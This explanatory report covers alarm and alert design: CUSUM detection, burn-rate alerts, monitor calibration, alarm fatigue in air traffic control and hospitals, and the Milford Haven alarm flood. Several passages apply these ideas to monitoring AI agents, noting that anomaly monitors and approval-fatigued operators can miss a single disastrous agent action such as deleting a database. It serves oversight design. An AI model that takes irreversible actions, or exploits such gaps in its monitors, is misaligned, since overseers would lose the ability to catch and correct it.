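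Hysteresis gives the operator fewer alarms, but each one lasts longer. In Naghoosi's model, let a be the chance that the next reading is high enough to start the alarm, and b the chance that it is low enough to clear it. If readings are independent, the alarm is on for a fraction a / (a + b) of the time. For a reading that hovers around a single limit, a and b might both be 50 per cent. The alarm is then on half the time and starts about once every four readings. If a gap between the limits reduces b to 10 per cent, the alarm starts only once every 12 readings, but it is on 83 per cent of the time.

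### Adding up small signs of trouble

A persistence delay restarts whenever a single reading falls below the limit, which discards the evidence from earlier readings. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control, keeps that evidence. The method has an old connection with management by exception. In *Change Identification*, Lewis (1976) complained that managers were supposed to manage by exception when hardly anyone had defined the term, and proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause". This definition is closer to what Dekker and Woods call an anomaly, but it made detecting change the central problem.

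The simplest CUSUM keeps a running total. After each reading, it adds the reading minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In the table below, readings are in standard deviations above the normal average, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. After the fourth reading, a fault raises the average by about 1.5.

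| Reading | Value | Value minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fourth reading after the fault. A fixed limit of 3 standard deviations, common in factories, would have given no alarm because no reading came near it. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, quotes a 1976 finding that a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a chart with fixed limits.

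The allowance of 0.5 comes from the general form of the method, in which each reading adds the logarithm of how many times more probable it is after the change than before it. For bell-shaped data whose average rises by one standard deviation, that logarithm equals the reading minus 0.5.

The general form also shows what a shorter delay costs. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard result, which is that when false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

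ln(G) / D,

where G is the average number of readings between false alarms and D measures how different the readings look after the change. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 readings gives a delay of about 14 readings, and allowing one per million gives about 28. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. But if a better sensor makes the same fault show up as a rise of two standard deviations, D becomes 2 and the delay falls from 14 readings to between three and four.

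Statisticians have proved that no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the designer knows how the readings behave both before and after the change, but designers seldom know what an unfamiliar fault will look like. CUSUM also needs the change to last for several readings. It suits a bearing that is wearing out or an AI agent whose work is getting steadily worse, but not an agent that behaves normally all day and then takes a single disastrous action, because there are no earlier deviations to add up.

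### Graded alerts

A system with one threshold must either give the same alert for a 1 per cent risk and a 90 per cent risk or ignore the smaller one. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms with several levels that show the operator how likely the problem is to be real. For example, a yellow warning might be right 30 per cent of the time and a red alarm 90 per cent.

Experiments on whether this helps have given mixed results. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) had 60 students order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers of its product, which the students could not inspect themselves. Two groups had a single alarm. One group's alarm had a low threshold and was right 43 per cent of the time, while the other's had a higher threshold and was right 69 per cent of the time. The other two groups had graded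 systems with two or three levels of alert.

The students with three levels of alert were better at telling faulty containers from good ones than those with the single low threshold. Adding only one extra level made no significant difference. The group with the single high threshold did best, and overlooked the fewest faulty containers even though its alarm system was designed to miss more of them. Students in that group responded to nearly every alarm. Most of the students with three levels ignored the lowest one, so in practice they used the graded system somewhat like a single high threshold.

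Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave 18 graduate students X-ray images of luggage with a computer's assessment of each bag, shown either as "danger" or "safe" or on a four-step scale. When the computer was right 90 per cent of the time, students did significantly worse with the four-step scale than with the two labels, and worse than the computer would have done alone. When it was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time, the two formats did not differ significantly. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so a few people could have produced this pattern.

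In both experiments 30 per cent of the items were bad, so neither is a good guide to work in which one case in a thousand is bad. Operators also had to give the same yes-or-no response at every alert level, so they had to work out what "possibly" should mean. Grading alerts makes more sense when each level calls for a different action. For some problems, software companies page an engineer, sending an urgent message that may wake them up. For others, they file a ticket to be dealt with on the next working day.

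### Burn-rate alerts

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes how to choose between paging an engineer and filing a ticket for online services. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the failures the company has decided to tolerate. A service that fails completely uses up this budget in 43 minutes.

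A simple alert would fire whenever more than 0.1 per cent of requests had failed in the past 10 minutes. Google points out that this alert could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Requiring errors to persist before the alert fires would reduce the number of alerts, but the delay would be the same for large and small failures. With a one-hour delay, a total failure would use 140 per cent of the month's error budget before the alert fired. A service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger an alert with a 10-minute delay, although each failure would use almost 12 per cent of the budget.

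Google measures the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its budget compared with the rate that would use it up in exactly 30 days. Thirty days is 720 hours, so at a burn rate of 1 the service uses 1/720 of its budget every hour. To use 2 per cent in one hour, it must burn 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times as fast. For a 99.9 per cent target, that means 1.44 per cent of requests are failing. At that rate the whole budget would last 50 hours. The table shows Google's recommended starting values.

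| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Failing requests (99.9% target) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

These alerts respond faster to worse problems. A total failure uses 2 per cent of the budget in 52 seconds and sets off the one-hour alert without waiting for the hour to end. Errors that accumulate slowly produce a ticket instead. Google also requires the burn rate to be above the limit over a shorter period, such as the past five minutes. Otherwise the alert could continue for up to an hour after engineers fixed the problem.

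The method works poorly when there is little traffic. A service with 10 requests an hour is allowed only seven failures a month, so a single failed request would use 14 per cent of the budget and page someone immediately. Google suggests generating artificial requests, monitoring several small services together, or changing the service so that one failure matters less. With a very strict target, such as 99.999 per cent, a total failure uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond. Google advises making such a failure very unlikely by design, for example by trying each change on 1 per cent of users first. Bainbridge said much the same about industrial processes that can fail within seconds.

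Burn rates are also suitable only when failures are small and roughly interchangeable. Failed page loads fit this description because a user can try again, but an autonomous system's actions range from trivial to irreversible, and one deleted database could matter more than a thousand failed searches. Such a system could use burn rates for routine errors, but it would need the cost rule or a consent requirement for dangerous actions.

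### Fixed limits and learned scores

A fixed limit on a temperature or an error rate is easy to explain, and an operator can see at once why the alarm went off. But each limit applies to only one measurement. Many measurements in a plant rise and fall together, so one fault can set off a series of alarms. A fault can also set off no alarm at all, when each measurement is within its own limits but the combination is one that the plant doesn't normally produce.

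Software can learn what is normal and score how far new data departs from it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies this to AI agents, using monitors that learn only from runs in which the agent worked properly. The monitors measure how surprising the agent's behaviour is in several respects, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the surprise in each over time. The main advantage is that developers don't need examples of failures, which are scarce and may not resemble the next failure.

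However, surprise measures how unusual something is, not how harmful it is. An agent that uses a new but harmless tool will get a high score, while an agent that repeats a bad habit from its "healthy" runs will get a low one. What counts as normal can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift, and suggests comparing each score with what the recent past would predict. This reduces false alerts after a legitimate change, but a slow deterioration may shift the baseline too and never trigger an alert.

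To use the cost rule, a designer has to turn the score into a calibrated probability. A monitor is calibrated if about 1 per cent of the actions it rates at 1 per cent risk are harmful, and likewise for every other rating. Suppose a monitor rates 10,000 actions at 0.1 per cent risk when the true risk is 1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, it raises no alerts, and 100 harmful actions go through. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alert, those misses are as bad as 50,000 false alerts, whereas checking every action would have produced only 9,900.

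A common cause of bad calibration is a difference in base rates between training and use. Harmful actions are rare, so developers may train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the monitor's ratings afterwards. If the true base rate is one in a thousand, an action that the monitor rates at 90 per cent has a real risk of only about 0.9 per cent. A threshold of 0.2 per cent real risk corresponds to a rating of about 67 per cent. The correction works only if the harmful actions in use resemble the harmful ones in the training data, and the harmless actions resemble the harmless ones.

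Ratings can also be too extreme, close to 0 or 100 per cent when the evidence doesn't justify such confidence. Elkan notes that some classifiers make this mistake but still tend to rank cases in the right order. The remedy is to test different thresholds on real cases and choose the best, instead of calculating it. This requires enough confirmed harmful cases, which could take a long time to collect when only one action in a thousand is harmful.

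Average measures of calibration can hide a monitor's failure to catch harmful actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses expected calibration error, a standard measure that averages the gap between predicted and actual risk over all cases. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, a monitor that rates every action at zero risk has an error of only 0.1 percentage points, yet it never raises an alert. A monitor that rates every action at 0.1 per cent has no calibration error and is equally useless. It is more informative to check the ratings near the threshold and, separately, how many harmful actions the monitor catches.

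The threshold can also be set without probabilities. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors the quality of an AI model's answers in long conversations. For each detector, it uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms below a fixed rate in conversations where nothing changes. This method doesn't need calibrated risks, but it ignores how harmful a miss would be, and the false-alarm rate will hold only while normal conversations stay like the ones used to set the threshold.

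The same paper distinguishes between detecting a change and giving early warning of it. An alarm within 33 turns of a change counts as a detection. To count as an early warning, it must also come before the alarm on answer accuracy, and the signal must do this for different models without extra false alarms. A detector can therefore have an excellent detection rate and still give an operator no more time than waiting for the answers to go wrong.

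### The operator's response

The cost rule treats each alert as independent, so it assumes that the 500th alert of the day is no more of a burden than the first and gets the same careful response. But operators get tired and busy, and they respond less often when most alerts turn out to be false.

This can reverse the choice of threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold that produced 509 alerts a day had a cost of 750, assuming the operator checked them all. If the operator checks only half, chosen at random, the cost rises to about 2,900 because more than half of the harmful actions get through. With a higher threshold, the same detector might catch 76 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It would then produce about 58 alerts a day, at a cost of 1,250 if the operator checks every one. The higher threshold has the higher cost when every alert is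 checked, but it is the better choice if the lower one would lead the operator to check fewer than about 88 per cent of alerts.

Sorkin and Woods reached a similar conclusion in 1985 by treating the alarm and the person as a single detector. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they showed that the pair may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This finding would also explain why the students whose alerts had the highest threshold in Zirk and colleagues' experiment overlooked the fewest faulty containers. A designer who wants to use the cost rule therefore has to measure how often operators act on alerts at each threshold.

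## What happens when operators get too many alerts, or too many false ones?

An operator can trust an alerting system in two ways, which Joachim Meyer called compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, as a nurse does when she goes to a bedside because a monitor sounds. Reliance means staying at ease and getting on with other work when the system is silent, as she does when she leaves a patient alone because the monitor is quiet.

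Management by exception needs both reliance and compliance. Operators who don't rely on the system keep checking routine cases, so they save no work. They also have to comply with its alerts, or nobody deals with the exceptions it finds.

The same system may warrant very different levels of compliance and reliance. Compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance on the share of silent cases that need no attention. In the earlier example of a system taking 10,000 actions a day, fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts were correct, but only about one unflagged action in 19,000 was harmful. An operator would be right to doubt any single alert but trust that unflagged actions were safe. By this reasoning, false alerts should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

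People adjust in roughly this way, but not fully. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to the indicator's accuracy, but kept responding to it even when it provided no information. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), a meta-analysis of eight sets of results, covers people who could not see the data behind the automation's advice. They followed the advice more often when it was more accurate, and seemed to adjust their reliance more than their compliance.

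### Why false alerts can do more damage than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of error have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds.

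One group of eight participants had no aid, and another had an aid that spoke whenever the gauge left the safe range and was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. Over 80 trials, half of them with a real failure, one of these aids detected all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

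| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 72 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 8 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Participants with an aid that gave false alarms were significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings (the sensitivity score) than those with no aid, and took more than twice as long to report a failure. Participants with an aid that missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure.

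The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, yet its users reported only 93 per cent of failures. The group whose aid missed four failures in five reported about 96 per cent, because they kept checking the gauge. They still answered its few alarms immediately, in 0.37 seconds on average, so the misses had reduced their reliance on the aid's silence without affecting their compliance with its alarms.

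False alarms made participants less likely to act on an alarm and less likely to trust the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured participants' tracking error with the joystick at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Participants who expected false alarms but no misses had no reason to look at the gauge during this time, but apparently they did anyway. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and no more than 131 in either of the other groups.

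One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A participant could recognise a false alarm as soon as it sounded, but might learn of a miss only when the trial ended. Noticing so many errors may have led people to distrust the aid even when it was silent. The false-alarm aid also sounded nine times as often as the aid that missed failures, so the interruptions alone may have disrupted the joystick task.

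In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and tried to make the aid's false alarms and misses equally noticeable. When they were, both reduced trust by a similar amount. People complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the aid that missed collisions, as Meyer's distinction would predict.

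Under management by exception, the operator sees every false alert but may never learn of a miss. Compliance is therefore likely to fall as false alerts accumulate, while reliance may stay high even if the system misses many problems.

The experiment by Dixon and colleagues is an extreme case because half its trials contained a failure, and the aid prone to false alarms gave one on four out of five normal trials. Other work points the opposite way. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, misses hurt the performance of pilots monitoring nearby traffic, and a system that gave about four false alarms for every miss still helped them. A warning about another aircraft may be worth checking even if it is usually wrong, especially when checking takes only a glance.

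### How reliable does automation need to be?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the point at which imperfect automation stops helping in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), a synthesis of 16 studies that compared people with and without an aid. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues in *Separation Management* (2012), Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it made no significant difference. A few comparisons got 2 or −2 because the study had also found a difference between levels of reliability.

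They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the percentage of cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below about 70 per cent, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than help it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. They measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the estimated effect was zero at 65 per cent reliability, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval for that figure ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

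More seriously, only two of the 12 studies found that automation made performance worse. The same research group produced both, using similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the joystick and gauge. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point at all. Most participants in the 12 studies were also not experts in the task. Experienced air traffic controllers already perform well alone, so even an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time might hinder them.

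The percentage can also mislead, because it depends on which silent cases the designer counts as correct. Rein and colleagues calculated the reliability of the FAA's software on traffic from its Washington centre. Across all pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, the best version was right 96 per cent of the time, but most of those pairs would never have worried a controller. Without the harmless pairs on which the software had correctly stayed silent, its reliability was 19 per cent, so whether it passes the 70 per cent test depends on which pairs are counted.

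The problem gets worse when trouble is rare, because even a detector that never raises an alert is then almost always right. The 70 per cent figure is a reasonable summary of laboratory tasks in which trouble is common, but where trouble is rare, a designer should look separately at the share of alerts that are real and the share of harmful cases the system catches.

### Do controllers ignore real alerts?

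The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after many false alerts. Air traffic control seemed a likely place to find it. Controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close, and many of these alerts are unnecessary. The FAA commissioned a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 44 per cent at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow, so these rates may not show the severe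 cry-wolf effect they suggest.

The timing explains much of this. In 67 per cent of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they acted before the alert. About a third of the alerts were so short that either the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had gone away by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that the software had applied its rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information.

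Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect more directly in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five facilities to work out which alerts were false and whether an aircraft then changed course. Overall, 47 per cent were false, and the journal version of the study gives a range of 28 to 58 per cent across the facilities. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to real ones, as would be expected if false alerts caused controllers to ignore real alerts. Nor did they have more cases in which aircraft got too close. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert.

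This probably differs from the laboratory results mainly because controllers watch the traffic all the time. The alert is a second check on a job they are already doing, so when one sounds they usually know whether it matters. The students at the joystick had a demanding second task, and to find out whether an alarm was real they had to read an awkward gauge and do arithmetic. Controllers are also experts, and FAA rules require them to evaluate every alert without delay.

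The field evidence comes from only five facilities, and the lowest false alert rate among them was 28 per cent, so Wickens and colleagues could not compare their controllers with any who seldom got false alerts. If 28 per cent is already enough to make people sceptical, a further rise might change little. The result also may not hold at much higher rates. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African airspace, where 313 of 315 were false. Two real alerts are too few to tell whether controllers still respond to them properly.

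The air traffic control result offers little reassurance for management by exception, because it depends on operators who follow every aircraft and would often spot the conflict without an alert. An operator who answers requests from a fleet of driverless cars, or approves an AI agent's actions, first sees a case when the alert arrives. That operator's position is closer to the students', and checking each alert takes more effort, which can lead to approval fatigue.

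### The Milford Haven alarm flood

Even real alerts can overwhelm an operator if too many come at once. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

The trouble was mainly in a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of its columns was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column until it overflowed through the pressure-relief system into a drum that protects the flare, the tall chimney where the refinery burns off unwanted gas. The drum filled, and liquid ran into a pipe built for gas, causing the pipe to break.

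Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act. Warnings about the rising liquid were mixed in with alarms that required no action.

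HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists problems besides the alarms, including poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An overview of the process might have shown the operators that more liquid was going into the column than was coming out, but the control room screens didn't provide one. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but one of their valve readings would still have been wrong.

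Lessons in a summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) include limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and writing down the response each one requires. Operators need a specific alarm limit and a procedure to follow this advice.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Most of the numbers come from three documents. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999. The current version is the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), it aligns the guide's terms with the latest standards and adds material on remote sites.

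The others are the American standard ISA-18.2, last revised in 2016, and the international standard IEC 62682, which was developed from it and had its second edition in 2022. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives the link between poor alarm management and accidents as one reason for ISA-18.2. British inspectors count IEC 62682 as good practice, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

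The two standards use much the same targets, which apply to each operator's position in the control room:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate, very likely to be acceptable | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
| Average rate, most that is manageable | About 2 every 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Fewer than about 1 per cent |
| Share of all alarms from the 10 most frequent | No more than about 1 to 5 per cent |
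| Alarms that chatter on and off | None |
| Alarms that stay on for more than a day | Fewer than 5 on any day |
| Priorities | About 80 per cent low, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high |

EEMUA's long-standing benchmarks for normal running are similar. EEMUA also considers one alarm every two minutes probably too demanding, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. For the first 10 minutes after a major upset, it considers up to 10 alarms manageable, 20 to 100 hard to cope with and more than 100 excessive. At Milford Haven, each of the two operators would have had about 125 alarms in 10 minutes if they had split them evenly.

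These numbers come mostly from industrial experience and professional judgement, so a plant with 160 alarms a day is not measurably less safe than one with 140. A daily average can also hide bursts of alarms. A plant that is silent for 23 hours and then produces 150 alarms in an hour meets the daily target, but its operator gets 25 alarms every 10 minutes during that hour. The standards therefore also include a count of alarm floods, which begin when an operator gets more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and end when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

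The same thing can happen wherever many machines share a small pool of operators. For example, when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a burst of requests that created a backlog.

### Deciding which alarms should exist

To reach such targets, engineers use a procedure called alarm rationalisation. A team that includes operators and process engineers reviews each alarm and decides whether to keep it. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a signal that requires no response is not an alarm. The team can still show that information on a screen or record it in a log.

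The drum that overflowed at Milford Haven is a useful example, though the volumes and times here are invented. The team first writes down what causes the drum's level alarm, which is liquid flowing in faster than the pumps remove it, perhaps after an upset in another unit. If several faults could cause it, the team also notes how the operator can tell them apart.

The team next considers what would happen if no one responded to the alarm. Liquid would run into the flare pipe and might break it. If the only consequence were instead another alarm a few minutes later, the team would probably delete one of the two.

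The team then has to name an action, such as starting a larger pump or stopping the flow from the unit upstream. "Monitor the situation" isn't enough, because the operator is supposed to be monitoring already. If an automatic system deals with the problem before the operator can act, the signal is a report and belongs in a log.

Finally, the team compares the time available with the time the operator needs. Suppose the drum has room for another 40 cubic metres when the alarm sounds, and liquid is accumulating at 2 cubic metres a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes. If it takes 10 minutes to find the cause, reach the pump and start it, the alarm leaves enough time. If liquid accumulates at 5 cubic metres a minute, the operator has only 8 minutes and will be too late. The alarm would have to sound when the drum still has room for at least 50 cubic metres, and preferably more. If that would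 make it sound during normal running, the plant needs automatic protection instead.

The answers also determine the alarm's priority, which is high if the consequence is severe and there is little time to respond. The target of about 5 per cent for high-priority alarms keeps the team from giving every alarm that label, which would leave the operator no way to tell which to handle first in an emergency. The team records all its answers so that, when an alarm sounds, the operator can look up its cause and what to do.

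A full review can take months at a plant with thousands of alarms, so many sites begin with the few that sound most often. In a student dissertation, Snelgar applied an early version of ISA-18.2 to a site that had never managed its alarms. He identified the worst alarms over six months and found fixes that could cut the alarm rate by 40 per cent. That figure is a forecast, and it doesn't measure how well operators responded to the alarms.

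Reviewing alarms one at a time may not prevent a flood like the one at Milford Haven. Each alarm may have a sensible cause, consequence and action when considered alone, but a single failure can set off hundreds together, and the time available for each is estimated as if the operator were not busy with the others. Engineers deal with this by making alarms depend on the state of the plant. For instance, if a pump has stopped, the system can hide the resulting low-flow and low-pressure alarms and show only the pump alarm.

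Hiding alarms is risky because it can remove information the operator needs. For example, if a pump stopped because a pipe burst, a low-pressure alarm from further along the pipe could be the most useful clue. Designers should test the rules for hiding alarms on past emergencies, and keep the hidden alarms in a list that the operator can open.

### Hospital monitors

Hospitals have even more alarms than refineries. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. By comparison, the industrial target is about 150 a day for an operator in charge of a whole section of a plant.

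The researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment. Like the nuisance alerts in air traffic control, such alarms can waste staff time even when the measurement is correct.

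The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is stronger for nurses than for controllers, perhaps because nurses cannot watch every monitor while caring for several patients. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015). Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had had in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to a new alarm.

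This doesn't prove that the alarms made nurses sceptical. A patient who sets off many alarms may need more care, which keeps the nurse busy. Nurses might also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's alarms meant little. Whichever explanation is right, the nurse would respond just as late if the next alarm were an emergency.

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by delaying them, widening the limits that trigger them and tailoring those limits to each patient. Delays of 14 to 19 seconds have removed half or more of the alarms in some studies, as described earlier. Wider limits can have an even larger effect. *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a trial on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center. The hospital widened the standard heart-rate limits and changed the settings so that an audible alarm was meant to get an immediate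 response. Nurses could also adjust the limits for individual patients. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 87,800 a week to under 10,000.

Tailoring settings to individual patients seems, on its own, to reduce alarms less across a whole ward. In *Safety huddle intervention for reducing physiologic monitor alarms* (2018), a randomised trial by Bonafide and colleagues at a children's hospital, staff on some units used a daily meeting to discuss the patients with the most alarms and decide whether to change their settings. Those patients then had fewer alarms, but the units' overall alarm rates did not fall significantly. A few patients may produce a large share of the alarms on any given day, but new patients on the standard settings soon replace them, whereas changing the standard settings affects every patient at once.

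The Boston hospital reported no harm from a missed event during its trial of fewer alarms. Taenzer and colleagues' *Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events and intensive care unit transfers* (2010) describes another hospital, which began continuously measuring the blood oxygen of every patient on an orthopaedic ward. To avoid giving nurses too many alarms, the hospital set them to sound only when oxygen saturation fell below 80 per cent, whereas many hospitals use a limit of about 90. After monitoring began, emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patients discharged, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days.

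These results show that wide limits can be part of a system that helps patients, but not that they are safer than narrow ones, because the ward had no continuous monitoring before the change. A limit of 90 per cent might have caught some patients earlier, or it might have produced so many alarms that nurses stopped responding.

*Systematic review of physiologic monitor alarm characteristics and pragmatic interventions to reduce alarm frequency* (Paine and colleagues, 2016) found only eight studies that had tested ways to reduce alarms. Most tested several changes at once, so nobody could tell which one worked. Paine and colleagues considered wider alarm limits and alarm delays promising but unproven, and wanted better studies of possible harm.

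Missed emergencies are rare, so a short trial can easily record none. If a hospital records none among 300 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of patients. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 patients without a miss. Misses are also harder to recognise once the alarms that would have revealed them no longer sound. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording the alarms that the old settings would have produced and checking whether any of the silenced ones came before an emergency.

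## When is a good moment to interrupt an operator?

A message worth passing on can still cause errors if it comes at a bad moment. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about the wind. The crew dealt with the call but never went back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

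Once a case crosses the alert threshold, the system still has to choose when to alert the operator, which depends on what the operator is doing and how fast the problem is getting worse.

### What an interruption costs

An alert takes the operator from one task to another and can disrupt both. Going back to the first task takes time because the operator has to remember where they were, a delay researchers call the resumption lag. The operator may also skip a step, as the Detroit crew did. The new task is also delayed if the operator has not been following the process, because they have to work out what is happening before they can act.

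An experiment with a simulated ship shows how large this second drawback can be. For *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018), van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen asked 22 students to supervise a ship whose computer held it in position with its thrusters. The students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power, in 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half the scenarios, they had to leave the readings for the last two minutes and do an unrelated test of memory and attention. An alarm then sounded, and they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

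In half of the scenarios of each kind, the display put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly. The arrow stayed on, so a student coming back from the other task could see what had changed.

| Condition | Correct responses | Time to respond correctly | Mental effort (0 to 150) | Self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds | 50 | 64% |
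| No interruption, arrows | 70% | 14.8 seconds | 53 | 64% |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds | 79 | 59% |
| Interruption, arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds | 67 | 65% |

Without the arrows, the students were much less accurate after two minutes away and took almost 12 seconds longer to respond. With the arrows, they were about as accurate as if they had never left, but still took nine seconds longer. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed what had changed but did not remind the students what they had been doing.

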